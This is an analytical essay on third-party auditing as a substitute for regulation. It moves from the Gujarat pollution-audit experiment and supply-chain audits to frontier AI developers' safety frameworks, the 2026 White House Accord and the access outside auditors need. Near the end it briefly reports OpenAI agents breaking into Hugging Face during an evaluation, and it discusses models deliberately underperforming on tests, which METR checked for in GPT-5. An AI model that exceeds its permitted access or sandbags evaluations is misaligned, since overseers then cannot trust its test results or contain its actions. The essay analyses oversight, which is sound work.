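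Short and Toffel's second finding is the best evidence for this objection, since facilities that committed themselves under an explicit threat were less likely to follow through. They interpret their results in terms of normative motives, a firm's sense that it ought to comply, which enforcement can strengthen or weaken. A simpler explanation is that a firm that signs a commitment to escape a penalty may never have meant to keep it. In Glachant's model, such a firm will sign anything. The threat would then have attracted insincere promises without making any sincere firm less willing. Regulators should make fewer threats if threats damage goodwill, but if threats attract insincere promises, regulators can keep making them and should check the resulting promises more carefully.

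The facilities that made their commitments without an explicit threat still faced EPA penalties if they broke the Clean Air Act. Their good conduct therefore supports keeping penalties in the background, as the pyramid does, but doesn't show that a regulator can do without them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

Defenders of the pyramid reply that a regulator with no credible penalty at the top can only request cooperation. The SEC could discuss risks with the investment banks but could not compel their parent companies to act, whereas the utilities that INPO criticised in private knew that the NRC could shut a reactor. This comparison fits the reply well, but the two industries differ in too many ways for it to settle the matter.

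The reply is strongest for firms that would rather not comply. Facilities with clean records, by contrast, often did what they had promised, and a request might have been enough for some of them. A government that cannot impose penalties could therefore get some compliance by asking, but mostly from the firms it was least worried about.

Such a government might also get others to help monitor firms. In *Virtue or Else*, an article about Short and Toffel's study, Ruvinsky concludes that regulators' "watchful eyes" do more than their threats to make firms keep self-policing promises. Short suggests that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". This is a reasonable hope where outsiders can see the conduct. Campaigners can photograph black smoke from a public road, but they can't tell whether a factory tested its alarms last month unless someone with access tells them.

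## Can private auditors stand in for the regulator?

An auditor with a right to enter a factory can check conditions that outside campaigners can't see. A government with too few inspectors can therefore require every firm to hire a private auditor and submit the audit report. Because the firms pay, the state can cover thousands of sites cheaply. But a factory that hires its own auditor may look for one who is likely to report few violations.

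### Why a paid auditor might be lenient

Under the auditee-pays model, the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $500 a year in profit from each of 15 factories. If it reports that one of them exceeds a pollution limit, that factory will hire someone else, and the auditor will lose $1,000 over the next two years. If it reports a false figure and is caught, it will lose its licence and two years' profit from all 15 factories, or $15,000. An auditor that considers only money will lie if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 15. The incentive to lie may be stronger in practice, because a reputation for leniency attracts other clients and an auditor that invents readings saves the cost of taking them.

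*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes signs of the same problem among credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. It cites a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

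Even in very dangerous industries, the audited company sometimes still pays the auditor. In France, inspectors who doubt a hazardous plant's account of how it controls its risks can demand a review by an outside expert, but the operating company selects and hires that expert, according to Le Coze and Journé's collection. Hong Kong went further and let building contractors appoint their own employees as safety auditors.

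### The ordinary system in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors lie for their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Its Pollution Control Board, the regulator in the experiment with extra inspections, was responsible for about 20,000 plants. In 1995 farmers took the state to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by one of the audit study's funders. In response, the High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to commission a private audit every year.

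The court also added sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could withdraw an auditor's certificate for inaccurate reports, and it could close a plant that failed to submit an audit.

The board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the samples. The board did not follow up the reports because it thought them too inaccurate, and industry cited this inaction when it asked the court to scrap the scheme.

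The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% of plants above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit for particles, but the engineers found only 19% there. If the plants had cleaned up just enough to obey the law, the engineers would have found them in this range too. A reading slightly below the limit was probably convenient because it kept the plant out of trouble and looked less suspicious than a very low one.

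### What changed in the experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, had audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
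- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The auditor in the earlier example would no longer lose $1,000 by telling the truth, because the plant could not dismiss it. The auditor would also face a one-in-five chance that somebody would repeat any given reading.

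False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. The audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' network, gives the reduction as 28%. The size is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate,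 although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties may explain why these plants responded. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore greatly increased the expected penalty for the worst polluters but not for plants slightly over the limit.

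The experiment is strong evidence that private auditors can do some of an inspector's work. It doesn't show that they can replace a regulator's power to punish, because the regulator was already using that power. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty.

The board also needed enough authority to make plants submit audits. About 30% of the plants submitted none in a given year, and the new rules did not significantly change that share. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants avoided submitting audits under the old rules.

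### Which of the changes mattered?

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can keep the higher fee without doing the work, or return some of it to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, back-checks have to outweigh the business that a reputation for leniency brings. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to take proper samples.

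There is some separate evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helps. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling from season to season, then rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began. The timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, but the researchers did not introduce it at random, so something else could have caused the rise.

They estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures are far from definitive. They also say the results might weaken after two years if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with auditors.

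### What governments kept

Gujarat adopted part of the package across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant, and the plants pay a fixed fee. According to 3ie, the board's leaders had also approved back-checks in 2012, but as of 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the reason.

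This omission is serious because random assignment removes the auditor's fear of losing a client, but an auditor can still take a bribe or invent readings, and its report will rarely reveal either. The experiment did not test this version, so we can't infer from it whether the state-wide system works.

Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states, consulted widely on similar schemes and then changed nothing. As of 2019, firms there only had to certify their own compliance once a year. Neither state had a body of private auditors, whereas Gujarat had one because of its court case.

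In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to have a financial interest in the project or to audit their own earlier work. The government can permanently bar an auditor for falsifying data. Auditors have a right to enter premises and take samples only when a government body has assigned the audit.

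The Environment Audit Rules, 2025 leave audit fees to later guidelines. An agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the rules do not require it to repeat their measurements. Law and Other Things' legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The rules require auditors to keep project information confidential and do not require audit reports to be published, so neighbours and customers may never learn what an audit found.

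The rules describe private audits as a supplement to government inspection, and the ministry did not intend them to replace it. If an official's findings conflict with a private auditor's, the official's normally prevail.

### Foreign buyers in Bangladesh

A large customer can sometimes penalize suppliers when a weak government can't. In 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. According to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*, people blamed the foreign companies that bought clothes from Bangladesh as well as the building's owner and the government. The companies and the government then agreed to divide responsibility for overseeing the industry's safety for five years.

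A new Bangladeshi law required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, much like the one at San Onofre. One group of buyers, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, pledged to make its suppliers comply. Columbia Business School's *Improving workplace safety* lists Wal-Mart and Target among the Alliance's members.

For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 of the buyers to test whether the Alliance's enforcement made a difference. In the 2020 version of the study, the Alliance enforced the law at 41 factories chosen at random from 84. These factories complied better than the rest and improved on safety indicators, including physical conditions and awareness, with no apparent loss of efficiency. VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* describes the safety improvement as small but statistically significant.

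Unlike Gujarat's ordinary auditors, the buyers did not depend on the factories for fees and could take their orders elsewhere. They could therefore provide both the check and the penalty in the deterrence condition, while the state only set the rule.

But the improvement came from the better-managed factories. Poorly managed ones did not become more compliant or safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Managers of a badly run factory may not know how to make a committee useful, in which case they will respond to a threat by holding meetings and doing little else. These factories probably need practical help as well as pressure.

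Buyers also have a conflict of interest, because they want cheap clothes delivered on time. They took on this role after the public blamed them for a disaster, and they could lose interest as time passes. Foreign buyers would have no leverage over a factory that sells only to local shops.

### Auditors' training and ties

Companies that buy from distant factories often rely on private auditors to check whether suppliers follow a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male.

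The finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat result and covers far more countries, but it is weaker evidence because nobody sent engineers to count the violations the auditors missed. A supplier that pays for its own audit may be better run than one that waits for a buyer to send an auditor, and a second visit may find fewer problems because the supplier has fixed those found on the first.

If previous visits do make auditors lenient, a buyer should look for experienced auditors who have not visited the factory before. But Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments longer than a year may be better for complicated businesses.

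Differences in training also limit how far a government can treat auditors as interchangeable. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the state had dozens of certified audit firms that could all take the same water sample. Random assignment offers little protection if only three firms can do the job properly.

### Why financial auditors have an overseer

Investors can't inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on auditors to check its accounts. For the same reason, they can't easily tell whether the auditor did its job. In 2002 the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act placed the auditors of public companies under a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may carry out these audits, investigates auditors and sets fines.

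Under the law, companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. It did restrict the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, since a firm that earns large consulting fees from a client has more to lose by criticising the client's accounts.

Congress therefore tried to make dishonest auditing riskier, but did little to reduce what honest auditing costs the auditor. In the earlier example, the auditor would still lose $1,000 by telling the truth, but would be more likely to lose $15,000 by lying. This can work if the overseer examines enough audits and is willing to punish dishonest auditors. An overseer that only reads the auditors' reports would be in much the same position as Gujarat's board.

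In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for companies that check the safety and security of frontier AI developers. Some of these developers' evaluators already face questions about their independence. Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between developers and audit firms, and standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the firms they examine.

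These proposals are reasonable, but they rest on analogy with other industries. Gujarat's ordinary system already had certificates, a limit on repeat audits and a power to remove dishonest auditors, yet 29% of its readings falsely showed compliance. The successful version also relied on measurements that a second engineer could repeat a few days later. An auditor's judgement about whether a company manages a danger responsibly is much harder to repeat, and two honest experts might disagree.

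### Design features and the evidence for them

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor at random and pays a flat fee, independent experts repeat some measurements, and accurate auditors earn more. | Strong for the whole package, but from one Indian state over two years. Duflo and colleagues could not test the parts separately. |
| Someone can punish the firm for what the audit finds. | Fairly good. The plants in Gujarat that faced the harshest penalties cut pollution most, and Boudreau found better compliance where buyers enforced the law. Neither experiment varied the penalty itself. |
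| Auditors are trained and experienced but have not audited the same site before. | Suggestive. Hugill and colleagues found that such auditors report more violations, but not how many they missed. |
| A separate body licenses auditors, investigates them and fines them. | Analogy with financial auditing. The power to remove auditors did not prevent false reports in Gujarat's ordinary system. |
| Auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from the firms they audit. | Analogy only. |

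## What have frontier AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

Anyone auditing a frontier AI developer against its promises must first work out what it promised, because many of these commitments contain no number or deadline. Developers have mostly written their own commitments, sometimes with a government's encouragement. Gujarat's auditors had an easier start because the law set numerical limits for pollutants.

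### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, which the industry calls red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated pictures and sound, and public reports on what each model can and cannot do.

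The White House did not arrange for anyone to monitor the results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attempts to do so from outside by turning the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it met the indicator.

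Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though scoring by coin toss would produce 50% agreement. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. A general commitment to "protecting children", for instance, makes it hard to tell what a company must do to satisfy it.

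The 16 companies averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The seven that signed first averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. This fits the prediction that large and prominent firms contribute most to a voluntary scheme. It is much weaker evidence that the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because the first group's existing business practices may have suited the commitments better, as Wang and colleagues suspect. For example, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but such reports also serve as advertising.

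Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible, because none of the other five companies earned more than two of the three points, so the average can't exceed 21%. Rewards for people who report flaws had the second-lowest average, at 34%.

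Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, agreeing to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

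### Breach or silence?

A zero in the study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it can be too harsh. Suppose a company keeps its weights on isolated machines and watches everyone who copies them, but publishes nothing about this because a description might help thieves. It would score zero, as would a company that has no protection and publishes nothing. Scores can also be too generous, because the researchers relied on companies' own statements. A company could get the point by publishing a page about a secure research environment that it never finished building.

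A company may get more credit than it deserves even when its statements are true. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues observe that the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting such exploitation there, but they credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict them.

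OpenAI missed five of the 30 points, including two for reporting its models' limitations and the uses they are suited to. Public reporting was one of the eight commitments, so if the researchers' search was thorough, OpenAI fell short of its promise on both. It had not promised to publish evidence about the other three, which included the programme for detecting insider threats, so it may have done what they required without disclosing it, or it may not have done it at all.

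### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frontier AI safety frameworks, and anyone can check whether they did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found frameworks from twelve companies and listed six that had signed but published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework either, but they had broken no promise because they had never signed. Outsiders knew as little about their plans as about those of the six signatories.

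Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

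Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, so 34% is not a failing mark. The scores also measure what the companies committed to do, which may differ from what they do. The wording of the commitments is a more serious problem. In most frameworks, companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and leave the final decision to their executives. An auditor can't find a company in breach for not doing something it only said it may do, just as the auditors of chemical firms had little basis for finding a breach of "continual improvement".

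The audit scores matter most to anyone who hopes auditors could stand in for a regulator. The table covers the eight companies for which Stelling and colleagues discuss both kinds of audit. G42 is an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates.

| | Internal audit | External audit | What the company committed to on external audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G42** | 25% | 90% | Annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework |
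| **Anthropic** | 25% | 75% | Outside compliance reviews about once a year, limited to procedure |
| **OpenAI** | 0% | 50% | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but not of whether it follows its framework |
| **Cohere** | 0% | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems |
| **Microsoft** | 50% | 10% | Nothing concrete |
| **Google DeepMind** | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
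| **Meta** | 0% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
| **xAI** | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |

Amazon, Magic, Naver and Nvidia also scored zero on internal audit, bringing the total to seven of the twelve. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's high score for external audit warrants caution. But G42's commitment to annual audits is clear enough that another scorer would probably have rated it highly too.

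Anthropic's commitment is narrower than one would expect from its score, because its compliance reviews would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company wrote a report on a model's dangers before releasing the model, without judging whether the report was right. Hong Kong's officers did something similar when they counted the elements of builders' safety systems. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

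Stelling and colleagues report one fairly clear breach. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Outsiders could notice this breach, like the six missing frameworks, because the promise was to publish something. A failure to run a test properly inside the company would have been much harder to detect.

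### The frameworks now in force

The two highest-scoring documents soon went out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, a substantial expense for a company to accept without a legal duty to do so.

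OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's practice since the incident. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

Some of these commitments are easier to check than others. OpenAI writes that it believes the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. An auditor who could examine the network could check whether a training run had access. But OpenAI also writes that its safety advisers and a committee of its foundation's board "may" review and oversee its decisions. If neither group had seen a particular decision, an auditor could not call that a breach.

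OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, shows how much an outsider needs to know to judge whether a developer has kept a promise. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI committed to halt further development at its "Critical" level of capability if its safeguards were inadequate. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached this level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

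To check whether OpenAI kept its promise, an outsider would need to know when Astra crossed the threshold, what training continued after that, and how good the safeguards were by then. Only OpenAI has the full evidence, so readers of its announcement have to take most of this on trust. The date itself is debatable, because OpenAI first judged that Astra might be at the Critical level and then ran more tests before deciding that it was. OpenAI may well have kept its word, and it applied its strictest label to Astra at some commercial cost.

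### When the promisor changes the promise

A developer breaks a promise if it doesn't do what the version in force requires, and revises a promise if it changes the text first. Suppose a framework requires a pause at a certain level of capability, and the developer expects to reach that level in June. Continuing to train in June would break the promise. If the developer deletes the requirement in May, it can keep training without breaking any promise then in force, although the outside world faces the same model with the same safeguards. In terms of the deterrence condition, a revision can let the developer avoid both the penalty for a breach and the cost of compliance, leaving damage to its reputation as the main consequence.

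Revisions can also be improvements, because a developer may learn that a threshold was in the wrong place or that a test didn't work. But outsiders often can't tell improvements from retreats. In February 2025 xAI committed to have outside teams test its safeguards. By August it had replaced that commitment with a statement that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind wrote in one version of its framework that it would update its safety cases through red-teaming. In the next version, it wrote that it may update them if it thinks this necessary. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either change.

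A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. This was not a breach, since they were only in a draft, but a company that removes a threshold after its own model has exceeded it ought to explain why.

Anthropic's change was more important and more open. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped this unilateral pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

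The argument for such a condition is that a pause by one careful developer may not make anyone safer. If its rivals keep going, one of them will build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the careful developer will have lost its influence. Anthropic had already accepted part of this reasoning in its earlier policy. It said it might lower its own requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

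Another argument, which Stelling and colleagues mention in discussing the revision, is that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a company must stop training as soon as it finds a danger, its staff have a reason to avoid finding one, and might set an easier test or read an ambiguous result as reassuring. Similarly, an employer who is fined for every recorded injury may record fewer injuries. Staff may be more candid if a finding leads to a discussion rather than an automatic halt.

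Critics reply that promises that depend on competitors can weaken safety standards across the industry. Suppose three developers each promise to pause when their safeguards are inadequate, unless a rival is less than six months behind. If all three are within six months of one another, none has to pause. The pressure to cut corners on safety is also greatest in a close race, so the promise stops applying when it would be most useful. It would bind only a developer already far enough ahead to pause with little risk of losing its lead.

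Both sides have a point, and they partly agree. If pausing alone is futile, all the leading developers would have to pause together, which a promise by one company can't bring about. The old pledge still had some value because it gave employees and customers a definite standard to hold Anthropic to. The new policy leaves more to the company's judgement, including how far ahead it is.

Developers may also pause without a binding pledge. OpenAI writes that in 2026 it paused some internal training and held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is OpenAI's own account, and the pause followed a serious incident that had already damaged the company's reputation, so it is weak evidence that a developer would pause because of a worrying test result alone.

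Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike many developers, published extensive reasons for its change. They recommend change logs, and Anthropic now keeps something close to one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

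Anthropic also keeps an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of the safety goals it has finished or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match what all the participants in its public reward scheme had found between them. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, before its target date of 1 January 2027. Readers can check the result against the original goal, and could have noticed if the company had quietly made the goal easier. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the test and judged the outcome, so the archive is better evidence of what it promised than of how well it did.

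### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the commitments of 2023, were not among the six. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agreed to take four steps:

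1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
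4. Designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors.

As written, this goes further than several of the signatories' own frameworks did in 2025. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI scored zero on internal audit, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% on external audit.

Nobody can enforce the Accord, however. Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it created no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the one-page document as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also describes the approach as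 corporate self-policing.

The third step also has the weakness that Gujarat's ordinary audits had. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board ignores it, the four steps give no outsider a right to be told. A company can also leave the Accord without breaking the law, much as the investment banks could leave the SEC's programme.

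The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting with officials on 3 December 2026, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. After the December deadline, outsiders can at least ask each company to name its auditor and see whether it can. But the order is odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they could use to judge the controls.

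### What voluntary frameworks are good for

Companies can make voluntary promises before any law exists. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and they remained in place after the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. A developer that publishes a detailed threshold or agrees to an outside audit also makes it harder for its rivals to claim that doing so is impractical.

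Companies can revise their frameworks faster than a legislature can amend a statute. OpenAI was rewriting its rules within about a month of discovering the Hugging Face attack. A law that specified the old precautions in detail might have become as obsolete as the British rules on lead compounds. Stelling and colleagues think the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to learn from than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Such learning helps a company that is still working out how to test for a danger nobody has faced before.

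Legislators have also built on the frameworks. The European Union and California have both made frameworks part of their rules for AI developers, and in California a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The Accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September 2026 to admitting embedded evaluators. He then proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Legislatures can learn from such steps which duties developers can carry out.

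Once a law punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, the developer has a reason to promise less. It can easily remove the risk of a fine by replacing "will" with "may". A legislature that relies on companies' own promises therefore also needs to set a minimum for what those promises contain.

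## What can an outside auditor verify at each level of access?

The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors, but the accord's four steps don't specify what those auditors may see. An auditor who can read only a company's website and one who can search its computers might both report finding no breach. The second auditor's report would be much stronger evidence of compliance, particularly with promises about what happens inside the company.

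The table lists five kinds of access, from shallowest to deepest. Each is assumed to include all the access in the rows above it.

| What the auditor can use | A claim the auditor can confirm | A claim the auditor can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| **Public documents** | We publish test results with each release. | We ran the tests before release. |
| **The model, through an external interface** | The public version refuses common requests for help with cyberattacks. | Our safeguards cover internal use. |
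| **Non-public documents and answers to questions** | We have a written procedure for deciding on releases. | We followed the procedure for this release. |
| **Staff interviews and records** | We ran the tests before release. | We have no undisclosed models. |
| **Internal systems** | Our safeguards cover internal use. | The remaining risk is acceptable. |

Suppose a developer claims that it tested a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it in June. The model card describes the test, but this only repeats the developer's claim. An auditor who tests the model through the interface can learn what it can do now, but can't confirm that the developer tested it before release. An internal test report dated 20 May is better evidence, though somebody could have written it after the release. The auditor can be fairly confident that the test took place if the scores also appear in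 a log from 20 May, an email shows that a manager relied on them to approve the release, and an engineer remembers running the test. With access to internal systems, the auditor could also repeat the test on a stored copy of the model.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its inner workings, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. White-box access includes the model's weights, its training data and the documents on its development.

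Black-box tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. An auditor who gets a model to write a working cyberattack has shown that the model can do it. A failed attempt could mean that the model lacks the ability, that a safeguard blocked the request, or that the auditor prompted it poorly. Brundage and colleagues recommend also testing versions of the model without safeguards, to learn what would happen if the safeguards failed.

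A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, checked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. Answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, but those answers came from OpenAI itself.

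Even a sound test of one model can mislead readers about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier one that only employees use. It may change a filter the week after the audit, or combine safe components into an unsafe system. It may protect its public service well but leave its model weights easy to steal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered them.

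### How much should a clean report raise confidence?

Suppose that 70 of a developer's 100 safety claims are true, and that true claims always pass an audit. An auditor with shallow access who catches 20% of the 30 false claims lets 24 through, so a claim that passes has a 70 in 94 chance of being true, or about 74%. That is only four percentage points higher than before the audit. An auditor with deep access who catches 90% of the false claims lets three through, which raises the chance to 70 in 73, or about 96%.

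In general, confidence after a clean report is

t ÷ [t + (1 − t) × (1 − d)]

where t is the share of claims that are true and d is the share of false claims that the auditor catches.

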